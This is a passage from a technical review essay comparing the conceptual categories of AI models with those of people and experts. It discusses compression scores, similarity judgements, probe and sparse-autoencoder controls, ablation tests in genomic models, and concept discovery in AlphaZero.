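Shani and colleagues drew a broader conclusion, that language models compress aggressively while people keep "inefficient" categories that preserve nuance. Bolik and colleagues did not take up this claim. It rests on a score for any grouping C of the items X:

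L = I(X;C) + βD

The first term, complexity, is the number of bits that an item's group reveals about which item it is:

I(X;C) = log₂|X| − (1/|X|) Σ |c| log₂|c|

Here |X| is the number of items and |c| is the number in group c. For eight words, complexity is 0 if they are all in one group, 1 bit if they form two groups of four, and 3 bits if each has its own group. Complexity depends only on the sizes of the groups, so swapping a penguin in one group with a trout in another doesn't change it.

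The second term contains the distortion D, the average squared distance from an item's embedding to the centre of its group. D is zero when every item has its own group and largest when all items share one. The weight β sets how much distortion counts relative to complexity, and the researchers set it to 1 for their main comparison. A lower L means a better trade-off, and the models' clusters had a lower L than the human categories at every number of clusters the researchers tried.

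However, the distances in D come from the model's own embeddings, and k-means works by reducing exactly this quantity. Suppose a model represents each of five animals by one number: robin 0, sparrow 1, penguin 5, trout 6 and salmon 7. Suppose people's similarity judgements give the same numbers, except that the penguin is at 2. Each grouping below has one group of three and one of two, so the complexity is 0.97 bits for both. Their distortions are:

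| Grouping | Model's distances | People's distances |
|---|---|---|
| People's: robin, sparrow, penguin / trout, salmon | 2.9 | 0.5 |
| Model's: robin, sparrow / penguin, trout, salmon | 0.5 | 2.9 |

With the model's distances, L is 3.87 for the human categories and 1.47 for the model's clusters. With people's distances, the two scores are swapped. K-means would find tighter groups than the human categories even if the embeddings were random numbers. The lower L for the model's clusters is therefore largely a result of the method, and is not good evidence that models compress more than people do. A fairer comparison would also score both groupings with distances from human similarity judgements.

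Another problem is that complexity is measured in bits and distortion in squared distance. Multiplying every activation by 10 would make the distortion 100 times larger without changing any group, so a β of 1 has no special meaning. The researchers tested other values of β only to compare kinds of model.

Shani and colleagues adapted L from the information bottleneck, a theory that avoids circularity by measuring how much information a grouping preserves about something outside it. They explain that they had no such external variable and used similarity within groups instead. Research on human languages does have one. *Computational Explanations of Semantic Universals* (2026) describes how linguists measure the complexity of a set of words by the information it carries about speakers' meanings, and its usefulness by the information it carries about the things referred to. Using this approach,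 Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues, whom Shani and colleagues cite, concluded in 2020 that human categories of animals and artefacts reflect efficient coding. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with calling such categories inefficient.

*Learning is Forgetting* (2026) gives separate evidence that language models compress. It used a model's predicted output as the external variable and found that training first adds information to the representations, then slowly brings them towards the best possible compression. This result concerns the information a model needs for its predictions, and the paper does not compare the representations with human categories.

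The claim that people keep more nuance has some independent support. *The role of System 1 and System 2 semantic memory structure* (2026) treated free associations, definitions and category relations as three layers of a word network. Merging any two layers lost information for people, while the language models' layers were partly redundant. *Comparing Semantic Navigation in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o moved in smaller steps between items than people did and covered a narrower range of meanings. However, the narrower range could come from how companies train models to respond rather than from how the models represent categories.

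### Single words and models in use

The typicality test used words on their own or in the sentence "This is a robin." A word's static embedding is often an average over fragments, because Llama's vocabulary splits each item into 2.2 tokens on average, and those fragments also occur in unrelated words. Shani and colleagues report that the number of tokens did not explain the differences between models. Still, a model answering a question about robins uses many layers and the question's wording, so it may draw on knowledge that comparing two embeddings misses.

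Asking a model directly for typicality ratings gives better results than deriving them from embeddings. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge*, Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues (2025) review earlier work in which ChatGPT's ratings agreed with people's at 0.60 to 0.64. The psychologists who did that work had previously found that static embeddings predicted such ratings poorly. ChatGPT may have done well partly because its training text discussed typicality, for which the robin and the penguin are textbook examples. But the difference means that a weak correlation between embeddings and human ratings does not show that a model lacks the knowledge.

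The effect of model size also depends on the test. In English, larger models did not match human categories better than smaller ones in the clustering experiment. *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) reports that larger models' ratings of words on ten aspects of meaning, such as animacy and causality, were closer to people's, but size explained only about 16 per cent of the variation.

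Models had more trouble matching people on more specific categories. Pedrotti and colleagues asked 365 Italian speakers to name kinds of 187 familiar things, such as dogs or pasta, and gave several open models the same task. The models' answers showed low agreement with the speakers'. Of the best model's answers, 18 per cent never appeared in a large collection of Italian text, including a "red California fir", which does not exist. Comparisons with expert schemes may run into the same problem, because those schemes tend to consist of specific categories.

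### Why two objects seem alike

For images, the main source of human judgements is THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 kinds of object. Participants saw three pictures at a time and picked the odd one out. In choosing the hammer from a robin, a penguin and a hammer, a participant implies that the two birds are the most similar pair. Researchers can estimate similarities S from many such choices by assuming that

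P(i and j are the closest pair) = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)].

If the similarity is 2 for the two birds and 0 for the other pairs, people should pick the hammer 79 per cent of the time.

In *Dimensions Underlying the Representational Alignment of Deep Neural Networks with Humans* (2024), Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues used 4.7 million of these choices. They treated VGG-16, an image classifier, as another participant and computed 20 million choices from its representations. They then described each object with one nonnegative number per dimension, so that objects with high values on the same dimensions counted as similar. This gave 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network.

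Two raters classified each dimension as semantic (such as "food-related"), visual (such as "round" or "green") or mixed, without knowing whether it came from people or the network. People's dimensions were mostly semantic, while the network's were more often visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same tendency, though it was weaker in CLIP, which had learned from captions.

The overall RSA correlation of 0.55 between people and VGG-16 does not show this difference. Even dimensions that looked alike could differ. People's animal dimension was high for animals in general, but the network's was low for some animals and high for cages and wire mesh. People and the network also often chose the same odd one out based on different dimensions, so matching choices are weak evidence that they had the same reasons.

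An RSA score can also hide whether the agreement is within or between categories. If 1,854 objects were divided equally into 20 categories, only about one pair in 20 would come from the same category. The other pairs would dominate the correlation, so a model could score well by separating animals from vehicles even if it captured the similarities among animals poorly.

Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences*, used a method that compares two tables of distances between objects, one from people and one from a model. Without using the objects' identities, it looks for the matching of objects that makes the two tables fit best. If the model arranges dogs, cats and horses as people do, the method should match people's dog to the model's dog, but if the model has only the broad categories right, it may match the dog to some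 other animal.

With CLIP models, the method matched about 20 per cent of the objects correctly, compared with about 0.05 per cent by chance. Models that had learned from images without labels or captions did no better than chance on single objects, but their matches fell in the right broad category more often than chance. The results suggest that a network can learn rough categories from images alone, and that language helps it arrange objects within them. But the models also differed in their training images and design, so language may not be the only cause of the difference.

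### Training on simulated human judgements

Human similarity judgements can also serve as training data. There are too few of them to train a large network directly, so Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, had a model produce more. Their method, AligNet, appeared in Nature in 2025 and has four steps:

1. They took an existing image model as a teacher and learned a linear adjustment, x′ = Wx + b, that made its similarities fit the THINGS choices. The adjusted teacher predicted 61.7 per cent of held-out choices, and the limit set by inconsistency among people was 66.7 per cent.
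2. They clustered the teacher's representations of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and drew sets of three images, two from one cluster and one from another.
3. The teacher gave a probability for each possible odd one out, so the simulated judgements included its doubt.
4. They fine-tuned other image models to reproduce these probabilities, with a penalty for moving far from their original weights.

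To test the result, they collected new odd-one-out judgements from 473 people at three levels. Some sets contained images from broadly different categories, some contained images from one category, and some tested whether people noticed a category boundary. The table shows the percentage of model choices that matched the majority of people, given as a range across models. Guessing would match 33 per cent of the time.

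| Level | Before | After | One person against the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different categories | 36–57 | 66–69 | 62 |
| Within one category | 46–63 | 59–63 | 66 |
| Category boundary | 70–94 | up to 93 | 89 |

Before training, many models recognised category boundaries about as well as people did, but one was barely better than guessing when all three images came from different categories. It grouped images by category without capturing how the categories were related. In one model, for example, lizards were near some plants and fruits with a similar texture or background, and AligNet moved them closer to the other animals. Models could exceed the human figures because the majority's choice is more consistent than any one person's.

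Some improvement was to be expected because the teacher had learned from human judgements, but the improvement extended beyond THINGS to new images and participants. Accuracy also improved in 32 of 40 comparisons when the models had to learn categories from one example each. Muttenthaler and colleagues caution that human similarity judgements depend on context, may differ between cultures, and include errors that a technical system should not necessarily copy.

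### Eight classes instead of a thousand

Networks can come to match human similarity judgements more closely without being trained on any. Mehta and Bonner (2026), in *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, trained networks from scratch on about a million ImageNet photographs, changing only the labels. Some networks learned as few as two classes instead of the usual 1,000.

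The researchers created the labels by applying PCA to the representations of an existing model, such as CLIP. Splitting the images at the median of the first principal component gave two classes, and splitting at the medians of the first three gave eight. Networks trained on these eight classes had a higher RSA score against the THINGS judgements than the same networks trained on 1,000 classes. The eight-class networks also outscored every ready-made model in the comparison, including CLIP and DINOv3. A network trained on eight classes with 10,000 images did better than one trained on 1,000 classes with all the images.

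CLIP's own knowledge could also explain this result. A label with eight possible values carries at most three bits, but CLIP had learned from a vast number of captions how to divide images into classes. Mehta and Bonner therefore made eight classes from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. These labels also brought the networks closer to human vision than the 1,000 classes did, although they did slightly worse than CLIP's. Broad classes from WordNet gave similar results. Classes made from raw pixels did not bring the networks close to human vision, so the classes evidently have to be meaningful as well as few.

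The eight-class network was better for 82 per cent of the objects, so the gain did not come from a few categories. But each object's score depends mostly on its distances to objects in other categories, which broad labels teach, so the result doesn't show that the network arranges the members of a category as people do. Sevetlidis's networks are evidence against this, since training on families could erase differences between species. Mehta and Bonner accept that fine recognition needs further learning and suggest teaching the broad classes first.

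### Lay people and specialists

The THINGS choices came from 12,340 online participants judging everyday objects, and the typicality ratings for birds and furniture also came from lay people. Specialists may see the same items differently. Birdwatchers, for example, tend to recognise birds at a more specific level than novices do. Aligning a network with lay similarity judgments could therefore move it away from an expert taxonomy, particularly within categories that only specialists subdivide.

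In *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025) had models rate the similarity of 360 rock images from 30 geological categories. The researchers used these ratings to place each rock in an eight-dimensional space, and several of the dimensions closely matched people's ratings. For GPT-4o, the correlation was 0.93 for lightness and 0.91 for shininess, but only 0.32 for hue.

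They then used these spaces to predict how people learning ten rock types would classify 120 images. Following exemplar theory, they assumed that learners were more likely to assign a rock to a category the closer it lay to known examples of that category. The spaces from GPT-4o and Llama 4 predicted the learners' answers, including their mistakes, better than a space built from people's own similarity ratings. But most pairs of rocks had only one or two human ratings, which made the human space noisy, so this result doesn't mean the models capture human perception better than people do. The participants were also learners, so the study provides little evidence about how geologists see rocks.

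Training can change which things look alike. In *Categorization-driven perceptual learning changes perceived similarity*, people with no medical background rated the similarity of skin lesions before and after learning ten diagnostic categories, and their ratings changed. Of these studies, this one comes closest to comparing novices and experts on the same items, although the participants took only a short course and were not experts by the end of it.

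Context matters as well as training. The abstract of *An AI-Human Similarity Database for Studying Context-Dependent Representational Alignment in Medical Imaging* notes that similarity judgements vary with context and expertise, and that no large resource had systematically captured these influences. The database contains human and AI odd-one-out choices for sets of three microscope images of tissue. Each set comes from one disease, from one tissue with several diseases, or from different tissues. If pathologists and lay people judged the same sets, researchers could test which group a pathology model resembles more, and whether training like AligNet's would bring it closer to the pathologists or only to the lay people.

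## What a match proves about a model

Suppose one SAE feature is active on nearly every Baroque painting in a collection and on almost nothing else. It would be natural to conclude that the model has learned the category Baroque, but this conclusion depends on four premises:

1. The match comes from the model's training and not from the method that extracted the feature.
2. No cue that merely accompanies the Baroque in this collection explains the match.
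3. The model uses the feature to produce its output.
4. The feature supports the inferences that art historians draw from the category.

Measures such as AUROC and ARI don't test any of these, so a feature could get a perfect score even if one or more of them were false.

### Learned by the model or added by the method

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may contribute knowledge that the representation lacks. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measures this by training probes on two tasks. In the real task, the probe predicts parts of speech from the representations of ELMo, an early language model. In the control task, each word in the vocabulary is given a random part of speech that stays the same in every sentence, so a probe can learn the task only by memorising the words one by one. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real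 task minus its accuracy on the control task.

| Probe | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes were about equally accurate on real parts of speech. But the one with 1,000 hidden units could memorise almost any labelling, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo.

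*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the probed property. Low selectivity is harder to interpret. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a new kind of probe looked unselective because it reached 74 per cent on a control task, but other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. A representation that identifies each word makes any labelling of words easier to learn, including a random one.

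A similar control for paintings would assign each artist a random style. If a probe learned to label Vermeer's paintings Romantic as easily as Baroque, the representation might only identify the painter, and the probe would have learned which style to assign to each one.

Control tasks change the labels, but researchers can also repeat the whole analysis on a copy of the network with random weights. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends this and takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. A standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. Similarly, a probe in the 2025 paper did better than chance at telling positive from negative film reviews, using a version of BERT that had never been trained.

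A random network is therefore often a better baseline than chance, as it also was in the study of vowels. If a probe for the Baroque were right 80 per cent of the time on a trained network and 74 per cent on a random one, training would account for only 6 of the 30 points above chance.

SAEs can also find plausible concepts in an untrained network. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models and on copies with random weights. They had a language model describe a sample of features from each SAE, then scored the descriptions. In the larger models, the scores for trained and random networks were similar.

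One likely reason is that text has a structure that random layers preserve. A random network still gives the word "Baroque" similar activations each time it occurs, so an SAE can find a feature for that word. Features from random networks were mostly active on one or a few tokens, while features at later layers of the trained models responded to a wider range. A feature that was active on descriptions of Baroque art in many different words would be better evidence of learning than a feature for the word itself. Heap and colleagues claim only that average scores for the descriptions cannot show what trained models have learned, not that SAEs miss it.

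The SAE may also contribute less than it seems to. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used trained models but fixed parts of the SAEs at random values, or limited how far those parts could move from random starting values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones, and 0.69 compared with 0.72 for matching single features to known concepts. The restricted SAEs could still learn something, so the result mainly casts doubt on the scores.

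The researchers also built artificial data from 3,200 known features. Three of four SAE designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of them, and the fourth recovered 43 per cent, although all four reconstructed the data fairly well. The SAEs found the most common features and missed the rare ones, which is a problem for expert schemes with many rare categories.

SAEs can outperform a random baseline when the task is demanding enough. In *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026), learned features clearly beat a random dictionary of the same size on biomedical matching tasks, even though rare features got extra weight in both dictionaries.

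### Symptoms, emotion, style and topic

Even a match that comes from training may depend on a shortcut. A model may have used forests to identify Romanticism, and letter frequencies across whole genomes might explain much of Evo 2's match to the tree of life. *Do LLM Embedding Spaces Recover Expert Structure?* (Zhu, Duan and Li, 2026) tested several such explanations for psychiatric categories.

The researchers used posts from 28 Reddit forums, written between 2018 and 2020. Seventeen forums were about mental health, including depression, anxiety and schizophrenia, and 11 were controls, such as legal advice, jokes and fitness. The researchers averaged the embeddings of each forum's posts and calculated the distances between forums for two sizes of the Qwen3 embedding model, with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters.

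For the expert side, they used a table that listed which of 14 symptoms were characteristic of each forum. The distance between two forums was

d = 1 − (number of symptoms both have) / (number of symptoms either has).

Depression and post-traumatic stress disorder have nine symptoms each in the table. They share five of the 13 that either has, so their distance is 8/13, or 0.62. RSA then compared these distances with the model's:

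| Forums compared | 0.6B, pretrained | 0.6B, fine-tuned | 4B, pretrained | 4B, fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 mental-health forums | 0.541 | 0.712 | 0.628 | 0.763 |
| All 28 forums | 0.703 | 0.758 | 0.735 | 0.789 |
| All 28, partial RSA | 0.567 | 0.651 | 0.609 | 0.682 |

Zhu and colleagues treat the first row as their main result. The control forums have no symptoms in the table, so a model can score well on all 28 forums just by separating mental health from everything else. The last row corrects for this with partial RSA. If M is the model's table of distances, E the experts' and C a table for the unwanted cue, the formula is

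ρ(M,E | C) = (ρ_ME − ρ_MC × ρ_EC) / √((1 − ρ_MC²)(1 − ρ_EC²)).

The experts' distances correlate at 0.71 with the simple split between mental-health and control forums. If the model's distances correlated at 0.50 with that split and at 0.70 with the experts' distances, the partial correlation between the model's and experts' distances, controlling for the split, would be 0.57.

The larger of the two pretrained models scored higher on the 17 forums, but their 95 per cent intervals overlap widely (0.40 to 0.66 and 0.51 to 0.73). These intervals account only for variation from the choice of posts. A different set of forums might change the scores further, as different vowels did in the phonetic study.

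In fine-tuning, the models learned to name the forum a post came from. The training labels contained no symptoms, yet the correlation on the 17 forums rose by 0.171 for the smaller model and 0.135 for the larger one. The increase alone doesn't show that the models learned more about symptoms. Symptoms may have helped them tell the forums apart, but the training rewards any cue that identifies a forum, including its jargon.

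The researchers then removed four other cues, one at a time. These are the results for the pretrained models:

| Cue removed | 0.6B | 4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.703 | 0.735 |
| Emotional tone of the words | 0.68 | 0.71 |
| Writing style, such as sentence length | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| Emotional and social vocabulary | 0.57 | 0.59 |
| Topic | 0.42 | 0.45 |

Emotional tone explains very little of the match and topic explains a good deal, but a substantial correlation remains in every case. However, these controls start from the scores for all 28 forums, so part of the remaining 0.42 may come from the split between mental health and everything else. It is unclear how much of the main result, 0.541, would remain after controlling for topic. Controlling for topic may also remove too much, since people who can't sleep write about sleep, and a forum's topics therefore contain real information about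 symptoms.

The labels are the names of the forums where people posted, not diagnoses. Anyone can post about depression, with or without a diagnosis, and the 17 forums include one for loneliness and one for support during the COVID-19 pandemic.

The table of symptoms also relies less on expert judgment than its name suggests. Two people filled it in, one with a background in computational linguistics and the other in clinical psychology, and a third resolved their disagreements. The first two disagreed on 23 of 392 entries, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.81. But 154 of the 392 entries were for control forums, where the answer was always no. A symptom could also count for a forum because the forum's description or rules mentioned it, so part of the table came from the forums' language, as the embeddings did.

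The most serious problem is that the table has no entry for hallucinations, delusions or mania, the symptoms that set schizophrenia and bipolar disorder apart. Every symptom it lists for schizophrenia also appears under depression, so these two are only 0.22 apart, while depression and anxiety, which often occur together, are 0.60 apart. Addiction and alcoholism have identical entries. A model could lose points for arranging these conditions as a psychiatrist would.

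Zhu and colleagues describe the table as a benchmark, not a clinical classification. Their results are good evidence that the models arrange the forums somewhat like a rough symptom checklist, but much weaker evidence that the models have learned psychiatric diagnoses.

### Readable information and used information

A model may contain information about a category without using it. Some philosophers would then deny that the model represents the category, although engineers call any list of activations a representation. *Representation in large language models* (2025) discusses the philosopher Jacqueline Harding's criterion that a system must use the information to perform a task. *Use and usability* (2026) similarly argues that information in one brain area does not help explain behaviour if it never reaches the rest of the system.

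Probes can detect information that a model doesn't use and miss information that it does. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined image models that count objects. At the last layer, probes could read the count from the parts of the representation that covered the objects, but replacing those parts with ones from another image did not change the model's answer. At middle layers, probes found little information about the count in those parts, but replacing them did change the answer.

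Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, found a similar gap within a single probe. They told the language model Gemma 2 9B to give false answers about whether statements were true, and used an existing probe for truth. They ranked SAE features by how closely their directions matched the probe's, and separately by how strongly a small change in each feature shifted the model's preference for "True" over "False". Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

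They then used ablation, which means removing part of the model to see whether its output changes. Removing 16 features that ranked high on both lists changed 13 per cent of the answers, compared with 6 per cent for 16 features that ranked high only for the probe and 1 per cent for random features. The gap was smaller on statements that weren't used to choose the features, at 12 per cent for the shared features and 8.5 per cent for the probe-only features. *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?* (2026) found that removing the features that mattered only to the probe changed none of a small Llama model's top predictions.

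*Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that ablation, or removing the direction that a probe found, doesn't by itself prove whether the model needed the information. Researchers often treat a large drop in accuracy as proof that it did, and no drop as proof that it didn't. Suppose a network stores the answer y twice, as (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Removing that copy leaves (0, y). If the rest of the network also reads the first copy, accuracy collapses even though the information is still there. If it reads the second, accuracy doesn't change even though the network depends on the information.

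Jiang tested this on small networks with artificial tasks. In one, a transformer had to track how deeply brackets were nested. Removing the probe's direction reduced the transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, but a new probe, trained on the altered activations, could still recover the depth perfectly.

A better test is to train a probe, remove its direction, train another on what remains, and repeat until no linear probe beats chance. Researchers then compare the loss of accuracy with that from removing a random subspace of the same size. On two of Jiang's tasks, removing a single direction had reduced the networks' accuracy by less than 5 per cent, which suggested that they hardly used the information. Removing the whole subspace eliminated 78 to 98 per cent of their above-chance accuracy in nine of ten cases, while removing random subspaces eliminated at most 4 per cent. The method removes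 only information that linear probes can detect, and in larger pretrained models it usually reached its step limit before the probes fell to chance.

If removing a concept does much more damage than comparable random removals, the output depends on something that was removed. The masking test in art and the removal of named Gleason features both produced this kind of result. But the output need not depend on the expert category itself, because a feature for the Baroque may also carry information about darkness or age. If removing the concept changes nothing, other parts of the network may contain the same information or make up for the loss.

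The result also depends on which output researchers measure. Geneformer is a foundation model trained on gene activity in single cells. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) ranked the model's 324 attention heads, the components that pass information between genes, by how well they matched known links between regulator genes and their targets. It then measured how well the model's attention patterns predicted which genes would respond when biologists suppressed another gene. Removing the 50 best-matching heads made no significant difference to these predictions (AUROC 0.701, compared with 0.704 for the intact model), whereas removing 20 random heads caused a small but significant drop, to 0.697. Yet removing the best-matching heads changed the model's raw output far more than removing the same number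 of random heads, so the model was using them, though apparently not for what their match with gene regulation suggested.

### The inferences that a category supports

Experts value a category because it lets them infer other facts about its members. A Gleason grade helps predict how a patient will fare. A biologist who knows which genes a transcription factor (a protein that switches genes on or off) controls can predict what will change if a cell makes less of it. A model that has learned such a category should support the same predictions, as the models in *Latent Taxonomies* did for their invented tree.

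*Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) applied such a test to Geneformer and a similar model, scGPT. The SAEs, one for each layer, produced 82,525 features in Geneformer and 24,527 in scGPT. Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which each feature was most active and checked whether they had an unusually large overlap with gene groups in five biological databases. At least one group matched for 52.4 per cent of the features in Geneformer and 31.0 per cent in scGPT. One Geneformer feature, for example, was most active on genes involved in cell division.

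The features also had some influence on Geneformer's output. Kendiukhov removed 50 well-annotated features one at a time, and removing a typical feature affected the genes in its annotation 2.36 times as much as other genes. The same test on scGPT showed no such difference, perhaps because it had to use placeholder values instead of real gene activity.

The features did much worse on regulation. Kendiukhov gave Geneformer data from cells in which biologists had suppressed one of 100 genes, including 48 that code for transcription factors. If the features captured regulation, suppressing a transcription factor should have changed features associated with its known targets. At least one feature changed in 92 of the 100 cases, so the model did detect a difference in the cells. But the changes matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors.

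To check whether the SAE was the problem, Kendiukhov trained a second one on cells from several tissues. It matched the targets of five transcription factors, but none of these were among the original three, so some or all of these matches may be accidental.

Genes that are active together don't necessarily control one another. If gene A switches on both B and C, B and C rise and fall together, and a model can learn to predict one from the other. But suppressing B would leave C unchanged. This kind of knowledge can help a model match the annotations, because genes in the same process are often active together. Kendiukhov concludes that the models learned which genes are active together, but little about which gene controls which.

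Two related results support this reading. *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models*, also by Kendiukhov (2026), found that the effects of removing features predicted the direction of real changes after gene suppression only 56.4 per cent of the time. In the study of attention heads, the normal variation in a gene's activity was a better predictor of whether it would respond (AUROC 0.88) than Geneformer's attention patterns were (0.70).

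The transcription factor test was hard to pass, though. The database of known targets is incomplete, each suppressed gene had data from only 20 cells, and on average fewer than three features changed per gene, which left few chances for a match. The result is good evidence that the annotations overstate what the features capture, but it isn't good evidence that Geneformer contains almost no information about regulation.

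### Sorting paintings by their pigments

A network could conceivably sort all of a museum's Baroque, Impressionist and Abstract Expressionist paintings correctly from only a chemical analysis of the paint, because painters used different pigments in different periods. Vermeer used lead-tin yellow in *The Milkmaid*, but painters gave it up in the eighteenth century, and titanium white became available only in the twentieth.

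Suppose an untrained copy of the network fails at the task, and the trained network also fails once researchers remove its information about pigments. The match then comes from training, and the network uses what it learned. But the network would group a copy of *The Milkmaid* made in modern paint with the Abstract Expressionists, and it would classify any picture from the 1650s as Baroque, whatever it looked like.

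A conservator could still rely on the network's groups for many inferences, such as when a picture was painted, how its colours will age and whether it might be a forgery. An art historian who hears that a painting is Baroque also expects certain kinds of light, movement and composition, and the network's groups support those expectations only as long as style and pigment go together. They always do in this museum, so no test on its collection could reveal that the network groups paintings by pigment rather than style, but a test on the modern copy would.

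## Concepts that experts lacked: the case of chess

If a model groups paintings in a way that no art historian recognises, it is hard to prove that the grouping is a discovery and not a mistake. Chess has a standard independent of expert opinion, because a good plan leads to better results whether or not anyone has a name for it. Chess programs have long been stronger than any human player, so they may have sound concepts that experts lack.

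### Human concepts in a self-taught program

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move and a prediction of the game's result. Its search procedure explores sequences of moves, using the network to judge the resulting positions. Its training included no human games, so it could not have learned human concepts from labels or words.

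In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) looked for such concepts by applying linear probes to all 20 layers of the network's main part at many points in training. Some concepts, such as king safety, threats and mobility (how freely the pieces can move), came from the formula that Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine, uses to evaluate positions. The researchers programmed another 116, such as whether a pawn is pinned to its king.

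Many concepts were hard to read from the raw board or the untrained network, but much easier from the trained network. Probe accuracy often began to rise around training step 32,000 of a million. Within the trained network, it typically rose over the first ten layers and then levelled off. A longer first version of the paper, *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021), reports that after ten layers a probe could explain more than 75 per cent of the variation in Stockfish's overall score.

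The researchers fitted a model to predict AlphaZero's forecast of a game's result from the difference between the two sides' counts of each type of piece. During training, the weights on the pieces settled close to the values that beginners learn, in which a queen is worth about nine pawns. King safety and mobility became important later in training. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and co-author of the paper, found a similar order when he compared games between successive versions of AlphaZero, before he had seen the other results.

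All this evidence is correlational, and in chess it is hard to change one concept without changing others. For example, if a queen is shielding its king from attack, moving the queen to safety puts the king in check.

The human concepts described the later layers less well. Probes for threats and material imbalances were most accurate at an early layer and much less accurate in later ones. The network may have used this information and then discarded it, or stored it in a form that a linear probe can't read. Probes could barely detect some pawn concepts at any layer. When McGrath and colleagues applied matrix factorisation, which needs no human concepts, they couldn't explain most of the factors in later layers. These factors could include new chess concepts, but also steps in choosing a move that have no wider meaning.

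### From lines of play to a concept

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, searched for new concepts by starting from AlphaZero's own choices. They wanted concepts that explain a plan, meaning a sequence of moves with a purpose. Their method begins with four steps:

1. They went through AlphaZero's games and picked positions where two versions of the program preferred different moves. The versions were 75 points apart on the Elo rating scale, so the stronger one should score about 61 per cent against the weaker.
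2. For each position, they took the line of play that AlphaZero's search had chosen, and inferior lines that branched off from it at different moves. They ignored pairs of lines that the search considered about equally good.
3. They recorded the network's activations after each move of every line.
4. They looked for a direction v in which the chosen line scored at least as high as the inferior lines at every step.

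In symbols, the last step is to

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ,ⱼ⁻ for every t ≤ T and j ≤ J.

Here zₜ⁺ stands for the activations after t moves of the chosen line, and zₜ,ⱼ⁻ for those of the inferior line that branches off at move j. T is the length of the lines and J is the last branching point used. As in matrix factorisation, keeping ‖v‖₁ small sets most of v's entries to zero, so the concept depends on few activations. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. The problem is convex, so a solution that no small change can improve is also the best overall.

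A list of zeros would also satisfy these constraints, so a working program has to exclude it, for instance by requiring a gap of at least 1 between the two sides. Suppose there are only two activations, with values (5, 3) and then (4, 2) in the chosen line, and (3, 2) and then (3, 2.5) in an inferior one. The best direction is v = (1, 0), which gives gaps of 2 and 1. The first activation is higher in the chosen line both times, while the second is higher only once and gets no weight.

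The researchers focused on layers 19 and 23, where AlphaZero's games varied in more independent directions than grandmasters' games did. At layer 19, AlphaZero's games varied in 8,269 directions and grandmasters' games in 7,857. This suggests that AlphaZero's games contain something human games lack, but the extra directions need not be useful concepts.

### Filters for teachability and novelty

Many of the vectors might describe familiar concepts or apply to only one position. To test whether a concept could be taught, Schut and colleagues collected other positions in which the same vector v separated AlphaZero's chosen line from an inferior one. They call these positions prototypes, and each can serve as a puzzle whose solution is AlphaZero's move.

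The student was the most recent earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20 per cent of a concept's prototypes. This requirement eliminated 97.6 per cent of the concepts. The researchers trained the student to imitate the final version's move probabilities on some prototypes and tested it on others. After 50 passes through a small set, the student played new prototypes as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 steps of self-play.

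Students that trained on prototypes improved more than students that trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, but they also improved more when the test consisted of random positions. The prototypes may therefore be good teaching material in general, and some of the improvement is probably unrelated to the particular concept.

The filter for novelty asks whether a concept is easier to reconstruct from AlphaZero's games than from human ones. The researchers ran both sets of games through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main directions of variation in each, h₁, h₂, … for the human games and a₁, a₂, … for AlphaZero's. The novelty score using k directions is

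N(v, k) = min_β ‖v − Σ βᵢhᵢ‖² − min_γ ‖v − Σ γᵢaᵢ‖².

Each term is the squared error left after the best fit of v with k directions. If the error is 0.30 with the human directions and 0.25 with AlphaZero's, the score is 0.05. A concept had to score above zero for every k the researchers tried, and 27.1 per cent of the remaining concepts failed.

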